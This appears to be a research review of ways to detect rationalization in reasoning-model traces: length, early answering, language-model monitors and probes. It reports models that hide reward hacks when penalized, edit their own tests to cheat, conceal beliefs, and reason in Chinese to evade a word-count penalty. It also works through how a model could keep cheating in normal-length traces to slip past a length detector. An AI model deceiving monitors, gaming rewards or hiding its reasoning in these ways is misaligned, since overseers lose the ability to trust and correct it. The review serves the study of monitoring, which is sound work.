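One experiment rewarded Llama 3 8B for complying with harmful requests, and four others rewarded it for recommending a risky option, a safe one, an immediate payoff or a later one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt and trained on the best and worst of them.

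The researchers then gave each trained model written principles that opposed what it had learned. As training went on, the models broke these principles more often, and in their traces they increasingly distorted the principles to fit what they did. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning in each trace was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the traces, and the two ratings differed by at most one point on 46 of them.

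To test monitoring, the researchers asked the original Llama model whether each response followed the principles, once with the trace and once without. They counted the violations that Llama caught from the answer alone but missed after reading the trace. This count rose over training in every experiment. As the monitor, Gemini made this error in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained.

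The rising count alone doesn't show that the traces became more persuasive, because the models also broke the principles more often. If the trace misleads a monitor in a fifth of violations, the count rises from 2 to 10 as violations rise from 10 to 50. The count also leaves out any cases where the trace helped the monitor, and each experiment ran only once. Still, a trace can clearly make a weak monitor worse. Howe and Carroll note that developers usually monitor with small models to save money, and that passing uncertain cases to a larger model won't help if the small one is confident in a wrong answer.

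#### Faithful and still misleading

In one of these traces, the principles required the model to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate payoff. One of its reasons was "I may not even need it in a year". Even Gemini gave this trace the best possible rating.

The trace may still faithfully record what led the model towards the immediate payoff. The bias lies in which thoughts the model had and how much weight it gave them, so a monitor that checks whether the stated reasons led to the answer will find that they did. To catch the bias, the monitor has to judge whether the reasons are good.

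Early answering wouldn't have helped much here, because the prompt in the main experiments told the model to say which response it thought was right before it went through the principles. An honest model would also have had an answer at the start, and might have kept it because the principles supported it.

### Tracing an answer back to the hint

Anthropic researchers observed Claude 3.5 Haiku producing a rationalization by working backwards from a user's answer. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Instead, it used the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine.

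To check this, they suppressed the internal features involved, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and the trace ended at the new one. But in the problem that needed the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

These experiments give stronger evidence than a probe because changing the activations changed the answer, whereas a probe shows only that activations predict a label. Trace length can miss a rationalization like this one, since an invented cosine of 0.8 takes no more tokens than a computed one.

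The method is far from practical as a detector, though. The researchers chose the example with a good idea of what they would find, and they couldn't explain with it why the model turned to the user's answer. For now, the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for searching thousands of traces.

### Do probes work on unfamiliar cases?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares two probes with a monitor and with a detector that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looks for a pattern in its answers. Each method is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

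On models told to lie, the two probes and the third detector had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. On these models, the two probes fell to 0.52 and 0.65 and the third detector to 0.50, while the monitor scored 0.82.

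The monitor had an advantage because the researchers kept only the responses whose traces clearly revealed the hidden belief. The probes' performance also fell partly because of where the researchers set the threshold for calling a response a lie. Both probes had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they still ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time.

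Probes have done better elsewhere. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on AI agents that sabotage their tasks, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of honest steps. It reports that the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after the misbehaviour began than a monitor did. For one large Qwen model, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. But the probes were trained on as many as 152,980 examples, and they did far worse on the smallest models.

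There is also evidence from outside multiple-choice tests. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers removed or inserted articles that a model was using to make forecasts. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. In 78.5% of those cases, a probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

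Whether a probe works on new data seems to depend on how that data differs from its training data. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on the easier MMLU questions, and these also worked on the harder GPQA questions. Extra training on 20 of the harder questions barely improved them. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. This is a concern for reasoning models because their traces vary so much in length.

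How well a probe works also depends on the examples used to train it. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a given answer, and trained probes to tell these justifications from honest solutions. In every model, the probes could also tell new examples of the same kind apart. But in the two models with human labels to check against, they didn't reliably detect the traces that people had judged unfaithful. Probes trained on traces that didn't mention a hint the model had been given did somewhat better, at least in Llama, with an average AUC of 0.616 on wrong answers. Models told to rationalize may be a poor guide to models that do it unprompted, which is also a problem for studies of trace length that tell the model to lie.

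### Access, cost and labels

| Method | Access needed | Cost of checking a trace | Labeled examples | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | A token count | Almost none | Some, to learn what length is normal | Normal length changes with the model, question and settings |
| Early answering | The trace, and a way to make the model answer from part of it | Several extra answers | None for the test itself; a threshold needs some clean cases | Misleading where the model already knows the answer |
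| Monitor | A readable trace | A second model reads all of it | None | Easy to apply, but can miss what the trace omits or believe what it argues |
| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none | Often thousands | Varies widely |

Probes add little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined probes with simple features of the finished files and detected cheating in code with a mean AUC of 0.997, adding only 8 milliseconds. Training required 133,009 labeled examples, most of them labeled by another language model. The cheating was also often blatant. In tasks that let the model edit its own tests, it had changed them in 98.2% of the cheating cases.

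It is hard to do without labels. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), trained probes read early answers well, while tools that need no training for the task mostly don't. Early answering can supply some labels automatically. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used it to find where models settled on their answers, then trained probes to recognize that point from activations. This combines the directness of early answering with the low compute needed to run a probe, but the probe is trained only to detect when a model settled on its answer and doesn't show why it did.

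Language-model monitors are slower and more expensive to run than probes, but *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that probes alone tend to be less accurate, so developers often use a probe first and a language model second. This combination could partly address Howe and Carroll's worry about small monitors, because a probe's output doesn't have to depend on whether the argument in a trace is convincing.

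A developer can use all four methods on its own models, but a customer whose provider hides the trace can measure only its length. Length therefore matters most to customers who can't use the better methods.

### Has anyone compared all four?

No study has properly tested length, early answering, monitors and probes on the same set of known rationalizations by reasoning models. Mirtaheri and Belkin and Cooney and colleagues both left out length and early answering. Wang and colleagues found that early answering beat monitors at detecting reward hacking, but they didn't test probes. Boppana and colleagues compared early answers, probes and a monitor, but they looked at when the model settled on its answer, not whether it was rationalizing.

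Angdembay and colleagues come closest, with their human-labeled traces. They also separated right answers from wrong ones, which matters because a detector can look good overall just by spotting mistakes. The AUCs were:

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Shifts in early answers from step to step | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Monitor (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.830 | 0.679 |
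| Probe on Llama | Inconclusive | 0.67 |
| Probe on Qwen | 0.70 | Inconclusive |

The figures for early answers are calculated by treating more shifting as a sign of unfaithfulness, but the researchers had expected the opposite. On wrong answers, neither these shifts nor the number of steps was detectably better than guessing.

This comparison is still incomplete. Length here means the number of steps, not tokens, and the shifts in early answers don't show when the model settled on an answer. The researchers could train probes only on the two open models, with 126 to 200 traces per result, while the monitor's scores cover all four models. None of the four was a dedicated reasoning model of the kind that writes thousands of tokens.

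The monitor and the probe seemed to detect different things. On 144 wrong answers from Llama, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.05. The AUC was 0.599 for the monitor, 0.656 for the probe, and 0.699 for the average of their standardized scores.

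## Could a length signal judge a single answer, and would it survive training?

Even if a model writes much more when it rationalizes, a single long trace is weak evidence that the model rationalized. Honest answers usually far outnumber rationalizations, so most unusually long traces will come from honest answers. Comparing each trace with others for the same question should help, but researchers haven't tested how much. Training is also a problem, because developers already reward models for writing less, and a model could probably learn to produce whatever length they reward.

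### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that rationalizations are longer than honest traces by one standard deviation (d = 1), and that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. By the formula given earlier,

AUC = Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 0.76

If you pick one trace of each kind, the rationalization is longer about 76% of the time. But a working detector has to judge a single trace, so it needs a cut-off length above which it flags a rationalization.

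To find the cut-off, measure length in standard deviations above the honest average. If the developer can tolerate alarms on 10% of honest traces, the cut-off is 1.28, because 10% of a bell curve lies above that point. Rationalizations average 1 on this scale, so most of them fall below the cut-off too:

share caught = 1 − Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.39

If the model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are rationalizations, the detector catches 39 of them but also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest answers. Only about one in 26 flagged answers is a rationalization.

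A stricter cut-off makes each alarm more trustworthy, but the detector then misses nearly everything:

| Honest traces that trigger an alarm | Rationalizations caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 990 | 1 in 26 |
| 5% | 26 | 495 | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 1 in 6 |

For half the alarms to be correct, the cut-off would have to be so high that the detector caught only about one rationalization in 20,000. (The lower rows depend heavily on the bell curve, which real trace lengths follow least well at the extremes.)

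Experiments can hide this problem, because researchers often use about as many deceptive traces as honest ones. If half of the 10,000 answers were rationalizations, about 80% of the same detector's alarms at the first cut-off would be correct.

A weak signal can still help a developer decide which answers to check. An answer that triggers the first alarm is nearly four times as likely to be a rationalization as an average answer. Sending only those answers to an expensive monitor would cut the monitoring cost by about 90%, but 61 of the 100 rationalizations would never reach the monitor.

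Length is better suited to comparing groups of answers. Suppose a developer suspects that a new system prompt makes a model rationalize every time, and collects 100 answers with the prompt and 100 without. With d = 1, the gap between the two average lengths would be about seven times its standard error (the typical error from chance alone), which is easy to detect. But if the prompt affects only 1% of answers, the average moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the developer would need about 80,000 answers in each group for the gap to reach two standard errors.

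### Comparing a trace with its own baseline

Much of the variation in trace length comes from differences between questions, so a detector could compare each trace with a baseline of traces from the same model on the same question at the same settings. Good control questions provide a similar baseline in lie tests on people.

The gain could be large. In GPT-OSS, the logarithm of trace length was about 0.71 higher for lies than for truthful answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that log length has a standard deviation of 1 between questions and 0.4 between repeated runs of the same question. In a mixture of questions, both kinds of variation get in the way:

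d without matching = 0.71 / √(1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.66

d with matching = 0.71 / 0.4 ≈ 1.78

Matching raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90. In the example of 10,000 answers, if the detector flags 10% of honest traces, it would catch 69 rationalizations instead of 27. It would still raise 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

These figures apply only if the usual honest length for each question is known. In practice, the detector has to estimate that length from *n* honest runs, which increases the spread from 0.4 to 0.4 × √(1 + 1/n). With one honest run, d falls to 1.26. With ten, it is 1.69, but each answer then takes eleven runs instead of one.

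Morales and colleagues estimated only average differences and left detecting single cases to future work. They also left open whether the signal would hold for other tasks, for models that had learned to deceive during training, or for models trying to hide it. Because they published their results, it should be easy to test whether the signal can detect single cases, at least for lies told on instruction. For GPT-OSS, each question has up to 19 truthful traces that a lie could be compared against.

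Outside an experiment, honest traces for comparison are hard to get. Running the same prompt again may not produce any. If an expert's opinion in the prompt led the model to rationalize the first time, the model will probably rationalize the next ten times too, and the suspicious trace will look normal beside the others. Getting an honest baseline requires removing the opinion and running the prompt again. But that is the paired-prompt test, which already shows whether the answer changes, so the difference in length adds little.

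A length signal might add more where answers are hard to compare, such as pages of financial advice that differ every time. Even then, the opinion itself can lengthen a trace, so a fairer baseline would replace it with one of similar length that favours no answer.

### What happens when developers shorten traces

A baseline also goes out of date whenever the developer retrains the model. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers often use a length penalty, a training reward that favours shorter reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open reasoning models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods:

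- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed number of tokens and rewards the model if the remaining text contains the right answer.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty proportional to |target − length|.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. Right answers earn a bonus if they are among the shorter ones and lose reward if they are among the longer ones. Wrong answers can lose reward for being long but never gain it for being short.

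These methods would probably affect a length signal differently, though this is a prediction. ThinkPrune puts no pressure on a response that already fits the limit. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, a model could keep writing 1,000 tokens for a truth and 2,000 for a lie. But if it used to write 4,000 and 8,000, both would now have to fit into 3,000, and much of the difference may disappear. L1 looks even worse for a length signal, because a model that has learned to write about 1,000 tokens on request should do so whether it is lying or not.

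#### Less predictable answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether the traces were still useful to a reader. They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Other language models saw one question and the model's answer to it, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without the trace and then with it. For example, the second question might describe a patient who differs from the first only in having a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The score is

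gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of the 30 percentage points that were available, a gain of 0.3.

Training significantly lowered this score in 11 of 15 settings (five per model, including L1 with three different targets). In Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the traces by about 70% and cut the gain from 38.4% to around 21%. But when the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

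Most of the damage came from less consistent answers. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and its traces correctly named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium target, it also predicted diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. The traces still emphasized glucose, but the answers no longer followed it so closely.

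Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length. So you can't use the drop in length to judge how much a model's traces have deteriorated.

#### Outside influences mostly stay visible

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, which here means whether a monitor that reads only the trace can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, sometimes openly and sometimes through emails or browsing history. Training hardly affected monitorability in this test. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version (higher is better), even when its traces were 70% shorter. The shortest traces still usually began by mentioning the user's politics, which takes only a few words.

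In the other test, a medical question came with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. The score fell by 0.1 or less in most of the trained models, but with L1's lowest target, 512 tokens, it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The size of the fall depended on how far training had compressed the traces rather than on their final length. At L1's lowest target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 against Qwen's 0.83. This is another reason to compare a model's traces only with others from the same model. A developer could reasonably treat a sharp drop from the model's previous length as a warning, but no single token count is safe for every model.

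Some of the compressed traces left out the remark, and the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the remark in 40% of the answers that followed it, compared with 6% before training. Other traces mentioned it only as support for a medical argument. One Qwen3-4B trace rationalizes in a single sentence, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Anthropic found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, but here training made traces both shorter and less open, so a detector that treated long traces as suspicious would have rated them less suspicious after training.

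### Can a length penalty make models more open?

A separate experiment with a length penalty seems to contradict the fall in faithfulness. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics, reducing the reward for long correct answers, then tested them on about 5,000 MMLU questions with hints. The more training had shortened a model's traces, the more often its output mentioned that a hint had changed its answer.

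One explanation is that the original Qwen3-4B already admitted its hints more often in shorter traces, and the penalty only made short traces more common. The researchers tested this by calculating how often the original model would have admitted its hints if its traces had been as short as the trained model's. For the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase in admissions unexplained. The trained model therefore admitted its hints more often than the original at the same trace length, and the researchers don't yet know why.

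The two experiments use the word "faithfulness" for different things. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a trace helps to predict the model's other answers, while the hint experiment tested whether a trace mentions what changed the answer it accompanies. A model that sometimes follows a professor's hint and sometimes ignores it, but always says in its trace when it has followed one, would do very well on the second test and badly on the first.

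The admission rate is closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability, so the real disagreement is that one of these scores rose while the other mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. Differences in the penalties, hints and scoring could explain this. The admission rate includes only answers that changed to match the hint. The monitorability score also includes answers that the hint didn't change, and it falls if the monitor wrongly attributes them to the hint.

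Even among studies of hints, the result depends on what counts as an admission. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette reported in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) that a length penalty made traces less faithful, based on a search for words such as "professor". The later experiment largely reproduced this result with the same kind of search. But a keyword search also counts traces in which the model mentions the professor and then insists that it judged independently. When the later experiment's researchers counted only traces in which the model gave the hint as a reason for its answer, the same models became more faithful as the penalty increased.

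The penalty also made the model take more shortcuts. Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained only one mistake. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The model trained with the penalty was right 84% of the time, and in about half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at a glance. The difference is modest for roughly a hundred attempts per model, but it shows why a drop in length after training is hard to interpret. The model may be doing the same work in fewer words or doing less work.

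### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Length penalties don't target what a model writes, but in October 2026 Google described a penalty for shortcuts that accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), by Dragan and Popa, gives this as an example of why Google avoids penalizing the content of traces. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments by Cheng on the forum LessWrong.

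The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released.

Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number mentioned in the trace would fall from 89 to about 80. A monitor that could find only those hacks would show hacking falling by about 10%, when it had actually risen by 26%.

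Google has some evidence against the objection that models simply mention hacking less as they train. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Bowen Baker and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that models penalized for discussing reward hacks learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking.

Trace length might survive this kind of pressure better than a monitor does, because a model that stops using the word "hack" may still write about as much as before. I'd want to see that tested, though, since a model that stops discussing a shortcut could also write a shorter trace.

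### What if developers rewarded the effort score?

A length signal is unlikely to survive training that penalizes length. Suppose a developer notices that lies come with long traces and penalizes long traces to discourage lying. The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by lying in fewer words, and a reward that only measures length can't distinguish the two.

Models can often write much more or much less without much change in accuracy, at least on easier problems, so a model could use padding to make its lies and truths equally long without losing much of the rest of its reward. People can do something similar by deliberately slowing down their truthful answers.

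No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a length-based lie detector, so any answer about whether one would survive training is a prediction. The nearest evidence may be a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. Penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word count misses most of the text. Counting tokens would close that loophole, but it wouldn't stop a model from padding its reasoning.

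Baum (2026) explains the incentive more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. An agent gets a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If the agent still scores higher on average by breaking the rule, training can teach it to treat the rule as an obstacle.

The length detector from the start of this section shows how that could happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating earns an average of 9 points on a task and honest work earns 5, and that every alarm costs 20. The detector raises an alarm on 39% of cheating answers and 10% of honest ones:

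cheating = 9 − 0.39 × 20 = 1.2

honest work = 5 − 0.10 × 20 = 3

At first, the model gets more reward for honesty. But if it learns to cheat in traces of normal length, the detector also flags only 10% of those traces, and the reward for cheating becomes 9 − 2 = 7. Training then favors cheating, and the detector no longer reveals it. A better detector would delay this outcome, but the model would still gain by learning to evade it.

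Models could also learn to fool early answering, as the researchers who developed TRACE expect. Early answering might be harder to fool than length, because the model would have to give worse answers whenever someone cut its trace short, but nobody has shown how much harder.

The simplest precaution is to keep the effort score out of the reward and use it only to check the finished model. That should protect the measurement, but it won't prevent rationalization. Baum argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward ignores the reasoning, and Howe and Carroll's models learned motivated reasoning when only their choices were rewarded.

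A developer also can't assume that a model is unable to control its trace. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring such control didn't exist yet.

### Computation that leaves no tokens

A token count also misses any reasoning a model does without writing it down. Every model does some of this, but some designs greatly increase it.

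A looped model passes each token through its stack of layers several times, instead of once, before writing the next token. If there are *L* layers and the model goes through all of them *T* times, its effective depth is

effective depth = L × T

The open model Ouro-2.6B normally passes each token through its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Eight passes double the depth to 384, so a 500-token trace takes about twice as much computation in the layers without getting any longer.

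Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether the extra passes make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They gave two Ouro models questions along with helpful information. In five of the eight tasks, this information was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In some runs, they also told the model not to reveal what had influenced its answer. A monitor then judged whether the trace showed that the model had relied on the information.

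Their score allows for questions the model could have answered anyway. Suppose it is right 80% of the time with the user's guess and 40% without it. The guess then accounts for at least half of the right answers. A monitor that detects reliance on the guess in 30% of the right answers scores 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. (Scores can't exceed 100%.)

When the smaller model was told to conceal the guess, its score on logic questions fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. The score fell by 17 percentage points on science questions and 11 on engineering questions, with no similar decline on the other five tasks. Neither accuracy nor trace length fully explained these declines, so someone watching the token count would have had little warning of them. In some examples, the deeper model left out the guess or presented it as an independent check on an answer it had worked out, much like the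 compressed medical traces.

The researchers found no systematic difference between looped models and ordinary ones of similar size or depth, so this doesn't show that looped models are generally harder to monitor. Looped models that reason well are still scarce, and only the Ouro family let the researchers vary the number of passes.

The problem is simpler for a token count. If the number of passes is fixed, a longer trace still means more computation, and comparisons within one model remain fair. Between models, or between two versions of one model, the token count could fall while the computation rises. The Ouro models can also vary the number of passes from token to token, although the researchers' software didn't support this. With that feature on, two traces of the same length could need quite different amounts of computation. Latency might then reveal effort that the token count doesn't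 measure, at least on a machine with no other users.

This may already matter for leading models. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less monitorable than earlier ones and could complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. News reports suggested that the model uses a looped design, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It found, for example, that frontier models can solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning.

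A short trace therefore doesn't reliably show that a model did little reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and relevant details of a model's architecture. The architectural details would also help outsiders interpret token counts. If a new version of a model writes half as many tokens, someone who doesn't know how much computation each token takes can't tell whether the model is doing less work or only writing less of it down.
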